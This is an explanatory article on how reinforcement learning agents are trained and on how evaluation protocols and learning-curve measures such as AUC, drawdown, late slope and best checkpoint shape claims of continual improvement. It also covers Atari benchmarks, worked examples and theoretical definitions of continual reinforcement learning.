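# Continual improvement in reinforcement learning and how to measure it

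## How reinforcement learning agents are trained and scored

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, without being shown the right move. It acts, receives a number that grades the result, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever has brought higher numbers. Engineers have used it to steer stratospheric balloons and to match drivers with riders at Lyft, but nearly all such successes have needed a team of specialists, as Castro notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025).

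Reinforcement learning researchers have long aimed to build agents that keep improving for as long as they gain experience. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) calls this a traditional goal and cites work on it going back to 1985. It is hard to check whether an agent meets this goal, because the answer depends on choices that experimenters make before training starts.

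### The basic vocabulary

A robot vacuum cleaner learning its way around a flat is an example of reinforcement learning. The robot's control program is the *agent*, and everything outside the program, including the rooms, chair legs, dust and battery, is the *environment*. Once a second, say, the program reads its sensors and picks an action, such as moving forward, turning left or right, or returning to the dock. The environment responds with a new situation and a *reward*, a single number that might be +1 for each gram of dust collected and −50 if the battery runs out. One action and the environment's response make up one *environment step*, the unit researchers use to count experience.

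The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. An *episode* is one trip from the dock, after which the robot starts afresh. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, or over a set stretch of time if the task has no natural end. A robot that gathers 40 grams and gets home earns a return of 40, while one that gathers 60 grams and strands itself earns 10.

Learning means changing the policy to increase returns, which requires the agent to *explore*. A cleaning robot that always repeats its best route so far will never find a dustier room off that route. But exploring lowers the agent's reward while it lasts, which complicates scoring later.

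Most agents learn to maximise a discounted return, in which a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. But experimenters usually score them on the undiscounted return. The mismatch is deliberate, because according to Machado and colleagues, Atari agents generally do better on the undiscounted return when they train on the discounted one.

### Two ways to learn a policy

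*DQN* (Deep Q-Network) is a *value-based* method that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. Its neural network takes in the current situation and estimates the discounted return from each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random to explore. Training then moves the estimate for the chosen action toward a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next situation. Because the target depends on the agent's own estimates, errors can compound, so DQN computes the target with a second copy of the network that it updates less often. It also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, which is called *experience replay*. Performance deteriorated severely without replay, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, the DQN researchers' own account.

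*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), which dates from 2017, is a *policy-gradient* method. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook (Bista, 2026), groups it with the methods that optimise the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. The network outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays for a while, compares how each action turned out with what it had predicted for that situation, and makes the better-than-expected actions more likely and the others less likely. Too large a change can ruin a working policy, so PPO removes the incentive to move any action's probability by more than a set fraction per round, typically 10 or 20 per cent. It then discards the batch of experience and collects a new one. DQN can reuse old steps many times, which is one reason PPO usually needs more of them.

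### What a learning curve can show

An agent's *learning curve* is a plot of its performance against the number of steps it has taken. Three properties of that curve matter for continual improvement.

*Sample efficiency* is how much performance an agent gains from a given amount of experience. High sample efficiency appears on the plot as an early, steep rise. It matters most when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot.

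A *run* is one training of an agent from scratch with its own random seed. *Stability* is how well an agent avoids losing performance it has reached within a run. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with an older method that uses hand-designed image features on the game Centipede. The older method reached a high score early, but then its score plummeted. DQN's best score was much lower, but it kept its gains better, though not perfectly.

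*Sustained improvement* means performance that is still rising late in training, where there is room to rise. A learning curve that goes flat at 5 points in Pong is a plateau, but one that goes flat at 21 is not, because 21 is the maximum score.

### The Atari games

Much of the evidence on all three properties comes from old video games. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013, connects learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The standard suite has 60 games. The agent receives the screen image as input, chooses among up to 18 joystick actions and gets changes in the game score as reward. The games are varied, and professional designers made them for people to play, so researchers could not tailor them to a favourite method.

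The Atari 2600 console has no source of randomness, so the same actions always produce the same game and a program can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues built such a program, the Brute, which averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, nearly double DQN's 3,501. They then introduced *sticky actions*, where the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Many later experiments use sticky actions for this reason.

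**Frames and steps.** Experimenters often measure Atari experience in screen frames rather than environment steps. The usual set-up repeats each chosen action for four frames, so 200 million frames, the standard length since DQN, are 50 million steps. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about 38 days of continuous play. Dividing by four does not always give the number of steps. In the Atari experiments of *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), two layers of software each repeated actions four times, so every action lasted 16 frames. The agent therefore made a quarter as many decisions per frame as in the usual set-up and could react only about four times a second.

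**The human-normalised score.** A point in Breakout is worth far more than a point in Private Eye, so raw scores do not compare across games. The DQN researchers put them on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A human-normalised score puts random play at 0 and the human reference at 1 (or 0 and 100 per cent). *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. The STORM agent has a published Breakout score of 16.0, so its normalised score is (16.0 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 0.50.

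The "human" in this score is the professional games tester whom the DQN researchers employed, so a score of one half does not mean "half as good as people". Scores can also exceed 1. STORM's published 80 points in Boxing, where the tester managed only 12.1, normalise to about 6.7. A normalised score is only as reliable as the raw score it is calculated from. When Lu and colleagues trained STORM again, in a single run, it averaged 36.9 in Breakout over 20 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 69.4. That average normalises to 1.22, compared with the earlier figure of about one half for the same agent in the same game.

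### What an evaluation protocol decides

The *evaluation protocol* is the set of rules for how long agents train, how many times the experiment is repeated, when and how agents are scored, and how the designer chooses their settings. Two careful laboratories using different protocols can reach opposite conclusions about which of two algorithms is better.

The first Atari benchmarks trained every agent for a fixed number of episodes. In many games a better player survives longer, so agents that learned early also got more experience, which widened their lead. Training every agent for the same number of steps or frames removes this advantage.

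Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that a short budget of training steps measures early learning, a longer one measures whether the agent gets near the best achievable performance, and a very long one measures whether it stays there. Published Atari experiments range from 100,000 steps (a benchmark for sample efficiency) to 50 million, and Castro suspects that computing costs have driven most of these choices. The budget is critical for studying continual improvement, because if training stops while performance is still rising, we can't tell how far it would have risen.

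The maximum length of an episode can change results. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A good agent needs 80 to 120 steps, but in the original version an untrained agent could take a few thousand in its first episode. A popular later version sends the car back to the start after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues ran one neural-network algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits gave better average scores and much less variation between runs because the resets freed stuck agents.

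Two runs of the same algorithm can score very differently because they start from different random weights and collect different experience, so an average score can depend heavily on the number of runs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a project in which a language model evolves new learning algorithms, gives an example from Mountain Car with the 200-step limit. Each run of one evolved algorithm either solved the problem, scoring around −130, or failed, scoring −200. A first sample of three runs included two failures and averaged −178.6. Ten runs included eight successes and averaged −144.9.

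Rare failures cause the opposite error. On another small problem, Patterson and colleagues found that about one DQN run in twenty went very badly, so a set of ten runs has roughly a 60 per cent chance of including no bad run. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even 30 can be too few when the results are skewed. Papers commonly fall well short of this standard. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), for instance, reports three runs on one set of tasks and five on another.

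**Scoring during learning or in separate tests.** An experimenter can score the agent on the episodes it plays while learning, so mistakes it makes while exploring affect the score. Or the experimenter can pause training at intervals, freeze the policy and score the agent on separate test episodes that it doesn't learn from. The experimenter can also switch off exploration in these tests, as Lu and colleagues do in Pong by removing randomness from the policy's choice of actions.

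Machado and colleagues favour scoring agents during learning, and propose reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at several points during training. They worry that an agent tested only at the end could spend all of training gathering information and playing badly, then switch to playing well for the test and score highly without having improved steadily. They object even more strongly to testing the policy at intervals and reporting only the best version, which in the Centipede comparison would preserve both methods' peak scores and omit the plunge that followed. The best of many noisy scores is also biased upward, because some of its lead is luck. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) adopts the 100-episode average for the same reasons.

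Separate tests have the advantage of showing what the policy can do without the random actions used for exploration. (This matters less in Atari, where policies with a little randomness tend to outscore purely greedy ones, so many "test" scores include some randomness anyway.) But separate testing needs an environment that the experimenter can stop and restart at will, and for a system already at work in the world, the reward it earns while learning is what matters. Scoring during learning therefore seems better suited to measuring continual improvement, with separate tests as a useful check on how much of the shortfall is due to exploration.

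*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) saves a frozen copy of the network's weights, called a *checkpoint*, every 10,000 steps and plays it for one episode on each of 32 maps. The results form a curve of 21 points, one per checkpoint. The paper also replays every checkpoint three more times to measure how much of the curve's variation comes from the test itself.

Test noise can look like improvement or decline. For example, a checkpoint might set a new best score only because it was tested from easy starting positions. To guard against this, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) scored a sample of agents on 100 fixed starting seeds and found that 50 were needed to distinguish a typical gain from chance. It then tested agents on the same 50 seeds every 100 training episodes.

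Curves with few test points are fine for comparing final scores but poor for judging stability, because an agent could collapse and recover between two points without the curve showing it. On one of its two benchmarks, *Three Steps at a Time* tests every 50,000 steps over a budget of one million. On the other, it tests 65 times but plots only 10 of the points, for readability.

**Tuning the hyperparameters.** *Hyperparameters* are the settings a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. Results can depend heavily on them. Castro describes a method whose inventors reported that it beat Rainbow, an improved DQN, when experience was scarce. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for limited experience and found it significantly stronger. Patterson and colleagues demonstrate a similar effect with plain DQN on a lunar-landing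 task. DQN clearly lost to a supposedly new algorithm when run with settings borrowed from another problem, but it improved dramatically after tuning.

The Arcade Learning Environment came with a safeguard in which designers tune their agents on five games and report results on the rest. Researchers never applied this split consistently. Some tune on all the games, a few tune separately for each one, and Castro finds that the split is becoming rarer.

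Tuning also uses experience that the learning curve leaves out. A designer who tries 20 settings for a million steps each and plots only the best has used 20 million steps to produce a one-million-step curve. Patterson and colleagues say that experimenters who tune in a simulator should treat tuning as part of the algorithm and count the resources it uses. Such tuning is mostly impossible outside a simulator. In their example, the operator of a data centre's cooling system can't realistically try even a handful of settings on the live equipment.

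## Measures taken from a learning curve

A full plot of a learning curve shows all three properties. Such plots are common in experiments on a few problems, but Machado and colleagues point out that 60 of them, one for each Atari game, are hard to take in. Researchers therefore usually reduce each curve to one or two numbers, and which numbers they choose can affect which agent looks best.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each train for 10 million steps on a task where the best achievable score is 100. The experimenter tests each agent before training and after every million steps. For now, assume the tests are free of noise.

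| Steps (millions) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent B | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Agent C | 0 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Agent A learns quickly and then stays at 60 out of a possible 100. Agent B gains 10 points per million steps from start to finish. Agent C climbs to 90 and then collapses. An experimenter who stops at 5 million steps would rank them C, A, B, with scores of 90, 60 and 50, while one who stops at 10 million would rank them B, A, C.

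### Six measures and what they reflect

| Measure | A | B | C | Property it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final performance | 60 | 100 | 20 | All three, mixed together |
| Best checkpoint | 60 | 100 | 90 | None of the three reliably |
| Normalised AUC | 55 | 50 | 55 | Mostly sample efficiency |
| Steps to reach a score of 80 | never | 8 million | 3 million | Sample efficiency |
| Maximum drawdown | 0 | 0 | 70 | Stability |
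| Late slope (points per million steps) | 0 | +10 | −10 | Sustained improvement |

In the formulas below, R₀, R₁, …, Rₙ are the scores at the test points, and t₀, t₁, …, tₙ are the numbers of steps taken by each point.

**Final performance** is the last score, Rₙ, or the average of the last few. It does not show how the agent reached that score. Depending on when training stopped, a final score of 60 could belong to any of the three agents. A scores 60 for most of training, B scores 60 at 6 million steps on its way up, and C scores 60 at 2 million steps and again between 6 and 7 million on its way down.

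**Normalised AUC** is the average height of the curve. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, calculate it with the trapezoid rule, which averages the two scores at either end of each interval, weights that average by the interval's length, and divides the total by the length of training:

normalised AUC = Σ [(Rᵢ + Rᵢ₊₁) / 2 × (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)] / (tₙ − t₀)

Agent A averages 20 in the first interval, 50 in the second and 60 in each of the other eight. These averages add up to 550, and dividing by 10 gives an AUC of 55. Agent C's ten intervals average 15, 45, 70, 85, 90, 80, 60, 45, 35 and 25, which also add up to 550. A and C therefore have the same AUC, even though A holds steady and C collapses. Both have a higher AUC than B, although B ends far above them.

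A and C tie because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the interval averages. If C's ten averages were sorted from lowest to highest, they would describe an agent that improved throughout, and its AUC would still be 55. AUC also depends heavily on the budget. Over the first 5 million steps, it is 61 for C, 50 for A and 25 for B. If all three agents held their last scores for another 10 million steps, AUC would be 75 for B, 57.5 for A and 37.5 for C.

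*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler formula, the plain average of equally spaced test scores. On the eleven scores above it gives 52.7 for A, 50.9 for C and 50 for B, so A and C are no longer tied. The results differ only because the trapezoid rule gives the first and last scores half weight, and the difference shrinks as the number of test points grows. With few test points, a gap of a couple of points in AUC may come from the choice of formula.

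Korniak and colleagues prefer AUC to the final score because agents with similar final scores can differ in how quickly and stably they learn, and because AUC relates to regret, the total reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. Their argument holds for speed but is weaker for stability, as is the similar claim by Maheshwari and colleagues that a high AUC shows an agent has kept up its performance. An experiment in the AltNet paper itself illustrates the problem. AltNet trains two neural networks that take turns acting, and resets each network after its turn so that it can learn afresh. On a running task with a simulated four-legged robot, a rival method that also resets its networks had a slightly higher AUC than AltNet (717 against 704), but AltNet's training was more stable.

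**Time to threshold** is the number of steps an agent takes to first reach a chosen score c:

time to threshold = smallest tᵢ for which Rᵢ ≥ c

The number of steps an agent needs to reach a threshold score measures sample efficiency directly. It ignores everything after the crossing, so C's collapse has no effect on it. The ranking can change with the threshold. Agent A reaches 40 first, after 1 million steps, but never reaches 80, which C reaches after 3 million. Researchers can also compare scores at fixed budgets, but the result can also depend on the budget chosen. Maheshwari and colleagues compared AltNet with the best of several versions of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method for controlling simulated robots. AltNet scored 52 times as much after 100,000 steps, 1.8 times as much after 300,000 and 1.3 times as much after 500,000. The first ratio is so large because SAC had barely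 started learning and scored only 0.84.

A time to threshold also depends on how the experimenter counts experience. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, trained four methods to steer a simulated car through an intersection without traffic lights. They count an experience every time the method uses it to compute a learning target. DQN takes one environment step per network update and learns from 64 stored steps each time, so its 2.5 million updates come to 160 million experiences. Another method, RCPI, simulates the rest of the drive for every action it considers. It came close to the best known solution within about 500,000 updates, so it looks fast when performance is plotted against updates. But it used about 36 billion experiences to reach its peak, about 660 times as many as the method that needed the fewest.

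**Maximum drawdown** is the deepest fall from an earlier best:

maximum drawdown = largest value of (best score up to tᵢ − Rᵢ)

Agent C falls from 90 to 20, a drawdown of 70, while A and B never fall. Drawdown measures only stability, since an agent that learns nothing also has a drawdown of 0. Test noise inflates it, because the best score so far tends to be a lucky one. If A's tests were off by up to 5 points either way, its best score could be 65 and a later one 55, a drawdown of 10 with no change in the policy. More elaborate measures use the worst few per cent of falls instead of the single worst.

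Xie and Liu use a simpler measure, the drop. They subtract the average score of the last ten checkpoints from the best score, then divide by the size of a reference score. With a reference of 100, and with the last score used in place of the average, C's drop is 0.70. The drop doesn't count falls that the agent recovers from. An agent that sank from 90 to 20 halfway through training and climbed back to 90 by the end would have a drop of 0 and a maximum drawdown of 70.

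Either measure must be calculated from the curves of single runs, because the average of runs that decline at different times can look flat. The five-run average curve for fitted value iteration, another of the four driving methods, levelled off. But each run had declined noticeably after its own peak, and the drop, which Xie and Liu calculated for each run and then averaged, was 0.356.

**Late slope** is the change in score per step over the last m intervals:

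late slope = (Rₙ − Rₙ₋ₘ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₘ)

Over the last three intervals, the slope is 0 for A, +10 for B and −10 for C, in points per million steps. It is the only one of the six measures that directly measures whether performance is still rising at the end of training. But an agent stuck at 0 and an agent that has mastered the task both have a slope of 0, so the slope needs to be read together with the headroom. B's slope of +10 can't continue, because B has just reached the maximum. Slopes are also sensitive to noise. If each test score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, a slope over three intervals would have an error of about 2.4 points per million steps. B's rise would still be clear, but noise could hide a real improvement of 1 point per million steps.

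Few papers report a late slope, but *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate one. Agentick is a benchmark of 37 small grid-world tasks, each with four difficulty levels, and Berseth trained a separate PPO agent on each combination. The average success rate during training was 0.243 after 500,000 steps, 0.329 after 1 million, 0.377 after 1.5 million and 0.393 after 2 million, so the gain per 500,000 steps shrank from 0.086 to 0.048 to 0.016. On 32 of the 37 tasks, performance changed by no more than 0.05 over the last 500,000 steps. Most agents appear to have been approaching a plateau, even though success rates below 40 per cent left plenty of room to improve. However, 2 million steps is a short budget for learning from images, and a slow rise could have continued.

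### The best checkpoint

The best checkpoint is the highest score on the curve. By this measure agent C scores 90, close to B's 100 and well above A's 60, although C's policy scores only 20 when training ends. Whether this drop matters depends on how the agent is used. A team that trains in a simulator and then freezes the policy can keep the copy it saved at 4 million steps, so the later collapse wastes only computing time. An agent that keeps learning while in use collects less reward after the collapse, and at 4 million steps nobody knows that 90 is the peak.

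Plotting the best score so far hides a collapse in the same way. For C, such a plot climbs to 90 and stays there, and its normalised AUC is 75.5, against 55 for A and 50 for B. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, plot this running maximum but print the current score next to it, so readers can look for a gap between the two. Their method makes DQN-style agents learn mainly from steps on which the current network and its older copy agree. Their headline result is a median gain in peak score of 38 per cent over ten Atari games, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 99 per cent. AUC improved more consistently than peak score, rising in all ten games rather than eight, and its average went from 0.174 to 0.323.

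Pleiss and colleagues plot these scores on a scale that runs from random play to the best performance they observed in any condition. This makes results hard to compare between papers. Agent A's AUC would be 0.55 in a comparison that included B, but it would rise to 0.61 without B because C's 90 would become the top of the scale.

A second problem is that noise inflates peak scores. Suppose again that each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Agent A has nine checkpoints with a true score of 60, and the highest of nine such test results is about 67 on average. With ninety checkpoints, it would be about 72. An experimenter who chooses the best checkpoint by its test score and then reports that same score will therefore overstate A's performance. The inflation is about 3 points for C, which has two checkpoints at its peak, and well under 1 point for B, whose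 last checkpoint is far better than the others. Reporting peaks therefore favours agents on a noisy plateau over agents that are still improving, and it favours agents that the experimenter tests more often. It also makes repeated runs look more alike than they are, because the best of nine scores varies only about 60 per cent as much as a single score.

Machado and colleagues' remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes. This removes the luck from the score, but C would still score 90.

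### Machado and colleagues on Atari protocols

By 2017 hundreds of papers had used the Arcade Learning Environment, and Machado and colleagues found that many of them compared results from experiments with different rules. The experiments differed in tuning, training length, randomness and when an episode ended. In many Atari games the player has several lives. Some researchers ended a training episode when the player lost a life, which helps the agent learn that dying is bad, and others ended it only when the game was over. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, because the life counter gives extra information about the game and they doubted that using it helps. They also found that papers did not consistently report how many frames each action lasted.

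Researchers have summarised learning curves in at least three ways. The first Atari benchmark tested each agent after training had finished. The DQN researchers tested the policy at intervals and reported the best version, and many later papers copied them. Other researchers proposed AUC in 2015. Machado and colleagues accept that AUC penalises brief spikes, but show that it fails on their Centipede example. There, the older method plunges but still looks much better than DQN by AUC, so the older method is a real counterpart of agent C.

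Their own proposal is to report the 100-episode average from training at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, and they encourage researchers to publish full learning curves as well. The early reporting points let a laboratory with little computing power compare its results at 10 million frames without running all 200 million. Applied to the three example agents at the same fractions of training, the protocol would give 20, 60, 60 and 60 for A; 5, 25, 50 and 100 for B; and 15, 70, 90 and 20 for C. These four numbers are enough to show A's plateau, B's steady rise and C's collapse. However, the last two reporting points are half of training apart, so the protocol could miss a collapse and recovery between them.

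*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* retrained Rainbow under the recommended conditions and scored it on a scale where 100 per cent is the human world record. Rainbow's median score fell from the published 4.20 per cent to 2.61 per cent. That 1.59-point loss is nearly as large as the 1.8-point difference between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Several conditions changed at once, including sticky actions, the life counter and the set of available actions, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from no longer reporting the best checkpoint. Most games also had only one run.

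The same authors found that the recommendations leave out the time limit on an episode. Machado and colleagues stopped episodes after 5 minutes of play, while Rainbow's developers allowed 30. In an easy game such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the longer limit alone makes the score about six times higher.

### What papers report in 2026

Machado's later work also scores an agent while it learns. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested Wayfarer, an agent that discovers its own multi-step skills, on ten hard Atari games with five runs per game. Each run's score is its average return over the final 10 per cent of training, with no separate tests. An appendix repeats the comparison with AUC. Rainbow and IQN (another descendant of DQN) swap places on this measure, so the one that did better at the end of training did worse over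 training as a whole. Wayfarer is roughly level with DreamerV3, a strong agent that practises in a learned model of the game, in the main results, but on AUC it is comparable or better on every summary statistic.

Other papers still base their main results on peaks. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) presents a method that controls simulated robots by searching over possible actions. Its results table for seven walking, running and standing tasks lists the highest return within each run, averaged over runs. The full learning curves are in an appendix. On running, the hardest dog task, the method's average peak is 613, compared with 406 for the next best method. Lucky tests are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the table doesn't show whether the agents were still at their peaks when training ended.

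The example agents show what a reader would learn from each convention:

| What the paper prints | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the final 10 per cent of training, as in Lintunen and Machado | 60 | 95 | 25 |
| Highest score in the run, as in *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* | 60 | 100 | 90 |
| Best checkpoint and drop, as in Xie and Liu | 60, drop 0 | 100, drop 0 | 90, drop 0.70 |
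| Scores at 5, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of training, as in Machado and colleagues | 20, 60, 60, 60 | 5, 25, 50, 100 | 15, 70, 90, 20 |

Some researchers choose the best checkpoint on separate validation episodes to guard against luck. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO to act as a broker in a simulated market, with five runs of 4 million steps. They saved a checkpoint every 400,000 steps, chose the one with the highest average payoff on 50 simulated market histories, and then scored it on 250 others not used for training or selection. They selected a checkpoint because PPO's performance can deteriorate late in training. The procedure gives a fair estimate of how good the selected policy is, but it also works around the instability, so the severity of the deterioration can't be determined from the final payoff.

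Xie and Liu choose each run's best checkpoint on 500 starting positions, score it on 4,000 new ones, and report the run's drop separately. D-DDPG, a method that trains one network to choose actions and another to grade them, did better than DQN on the first measure and worse on the second. At its best checkpoint, D-DDPG fell short of the reference solution by 9.9 points of reward, compared with 18.4 for DQN, and it needed about a third as many experiences to get there. But its drop was 0.946, compared with 0.105 for DQN, and Xie and Liu suspect that errors in its two networks reinforced each other. They recommend D-DDPG when experience is scarce and DQN when training has to be stable, and they advise against D-DDPG for a car that keeps learning after deployment.

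## Theory: what continual improvement means and what can be guaranteed

The measures in the previous section describe a learning curve after an experiment. Theorists have tried to define an agent that never stops learning and to determine in advance whether any algorithm is certain to keep improving. The definitions have become much more precise since 2023. The guarantees mostly concern problems far smaller than an Atari game, and they largely fail to hold when the same methods are applied to neural networks.

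### Finding a policy or learning for ever

Textbooks usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state (the situation the agent will be in) and reward depend only on the current state and action, and these probabilities never change. If there are finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy, a fixed way of choosing actions that no other policy beats. Once the agent has found one, it can stop learning without losing any reward.

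Many of the field's best-known systems stopped learning before they were put to use. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and AlphaGo mastered Go, but neither learned while competing. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix".

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) treat learning as endless adaptation. They define *continual reinforcement learning* as the class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning. "Never stop learning" is hard to define, so they build its definition from a few simple objects.

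A *history* is the full record of an agent's actions and observations so far. An environment is a function that takes a history and the agent's next action and returns probabilities for the next observation. An agent is a function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. Under this definition, a learning algorithm and a fixed policy are both agents. DQN, including its training updates, is a single function from histories to actions, because its weights at any moment follow from its history. We therefore can't tell from the function alone whether an agent is still learning, so a definition of continual learning has to compare the agent with something else.

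Abel and colleagues use a *basis*, a set of agents that the designer treats as the options to choose from. For DQN, a natural basis is the set of all policies its network could represent, one for each setting of the weights. A *learning rule*, such as gradient descent, picks one member of the basis after each new piece of experience. A basis *generates* an agent if some learning rule, by switching between members, reproduces everything the agent does. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many bases that generate it.

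An agent *reaches* the basis if there is at least one possible history after which it settles into behaving like a single member of the basis forever. A *continual learning agent* is generated by the basis and never reaches it. A problem is continual reinforcement learning if all of the best available agents are continual learning agents.

Abel and colleagues' example is a small grid world with ten versions, which differ in where the walls and rewards are. At every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the environment switches version, with no signal to the agent. They ran two agents that use Q-learning, the table-based ancestor of DQN. One kept a constant step size of 0.1, so it always gave new experience the same weight. The other shrank its step size to zero over time. Averaged over 250 runs, the first agent earned more reward. As they note, this is unsurprising, but a shrinking step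 size is what lets Q-learning converge to the right answer in a fixed problem.

An obvious objection to the definition is that it depends on the basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, the designer can make any continual problem non-continual by choosing a different basis. For instance, if the basis includes the constant-step Q-learner itself, that agent has "settled" from the start, because it never switches to another member. Abel and colleagues reply that any definition of learning needs some arbitrary reference point, and that in practice hardware and network size narrow the choice. That seems right for an agent that learns only by changing its weights. It is less clear for an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory. Such an agent has stopped learning if the basis consists of weight settings, but not if it consists of policies without memory.

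The definition also leaves out improvement. An agent that alternates forever between two bad policies never settles, so it counts as a continual learning agent. Good performance appears only in the definition of the continual learning *problem*. No experiment can confirm that an agent never settles, since every experiment ends. Abel and colleagues show that whether an agent settles is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer the question for every combination of agent, environment and basis.

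### Worlds too big to master

An agent in the grid world has to keep learning because the designers made that world change. The *big world hypothesis*, which Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024, is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent. This gives a reason to expect that agents also have to keep learning in worlds that weren't designed to change. Suppose a robot vacuum has enough memory for one floor plan and works in a house with three floors, spending a week on each. Even though the house never changes, a robot that relearns the floor it is on will probably do better than one that uses a single compromise policy for all three. Researchers call this relearning *tracking*, as opposed to converging.

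Experimenters can create a big world by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that such limits are ad hoc and hard to enforce, and that they lose the benefits of building larger agents. They instead place the agent inside its environment, which is an endless computation such as Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, and it can simulate any computer program. The agent is a program running in a finite patch of the grid, so there is always more world outside it, however large the patch is.

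One objective proposed for this setting is *interactivity*. Roughly, an agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but also predictable from its past experience. The experiments measure how much lower an agent's prediction error is when it keeps learning than when it stops. Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

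Lewandowski and colleagues construct a problem in which any agent that stops learning is suboptimal, whatever its size. The objective is interactivity rather than reward, and it favours continued learning by design. The result shows that a coherent problem of this kind exists, but experiments are needed to determine whether cleaning floors or playing Atari is such a problem.

### Evaluation without resets

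Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that standard evaluation doesn't suit continual learning. They object to modelling every problem as an MDP, treating a finished policy as the goal, scoring agents by expected total reward, and using benchmarks made of repeatable episodes. They think these practices reinforce each other. For example, an episodic benchmark has an optimal policy, so finding that policy seems like the natural goal.

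They replace the MDP with the *history process*, the same function from histories and actions to observations that Abel and colleagues use, and make almost no further assumptions, so no situation is guaranteed to recur. After each history, the agent in effect faces a new environment, and faces it only once. There is therefore no separate test phase, because the agent has been training on all its past experience and is tested on whatever comes next.

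Expected total reward is hard to estimate in a world that runs only once. Bowling and Elelimy propose *deviation regret* instead. At each step t, take the situation the agent is actually in and compare the return it would get over the next H steps with the return it would get if it changed its policy in some systematic way φ. Then average over all T steps:

deviation regret = (1/T) Σₜ [return from step t with the change φ − return from step t without it]

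The simplest change is to replace learning with one fixed policy. An agent is *hindsight rational* if its deviation regret goes to zero for every change on an agreed list. If the list contains every fixed policy, the agent must eventually do about as well as any of them, judged from the situations it encountered. In an arbitrary environment, this requires continual learning.

Deviation regret depends on returns that never happened, which an agent can estimate from its own data if it randomises enough. A more serious problem, which Bowling and Elelimy concede, is that deviation regret can't rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. Suppose a robot vacuum falls down the stairs and gets permanently stuck. No change of policy would then help, so its deviation regret goes to zero. A robot that is still cleaning, but slightly less well than it could, has a higher regret.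 Deviation regret is therefore a check on whether an agent adapts to its circumstances, and Bowling and Elelimy accept that leaderboards may still need expected return.

### Flat curves and headroom

An agent can keep learning without earning more reward over time. Suppose a task changes every 1,000 steps and a perfect agent would earn 1 point per step. A tracking agent earns 0.5 points per step for the 200 steps it takes to adjust to each change, then 1 point per step until the next change. It averages 0.9 points per step in every cycle, so its learning curve is flat and its late slope is zero.

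Suppose the task has ten equally common versions, and a frozen copy of this agent earns 1 point per step in the version it knows and 0.3 in the others. The copy averages 0.37 points per step, and its curve is also flat. Comparing the agent with its frozen copy shows how much the agent gains from continuing to learn, which neither curve shows alone.

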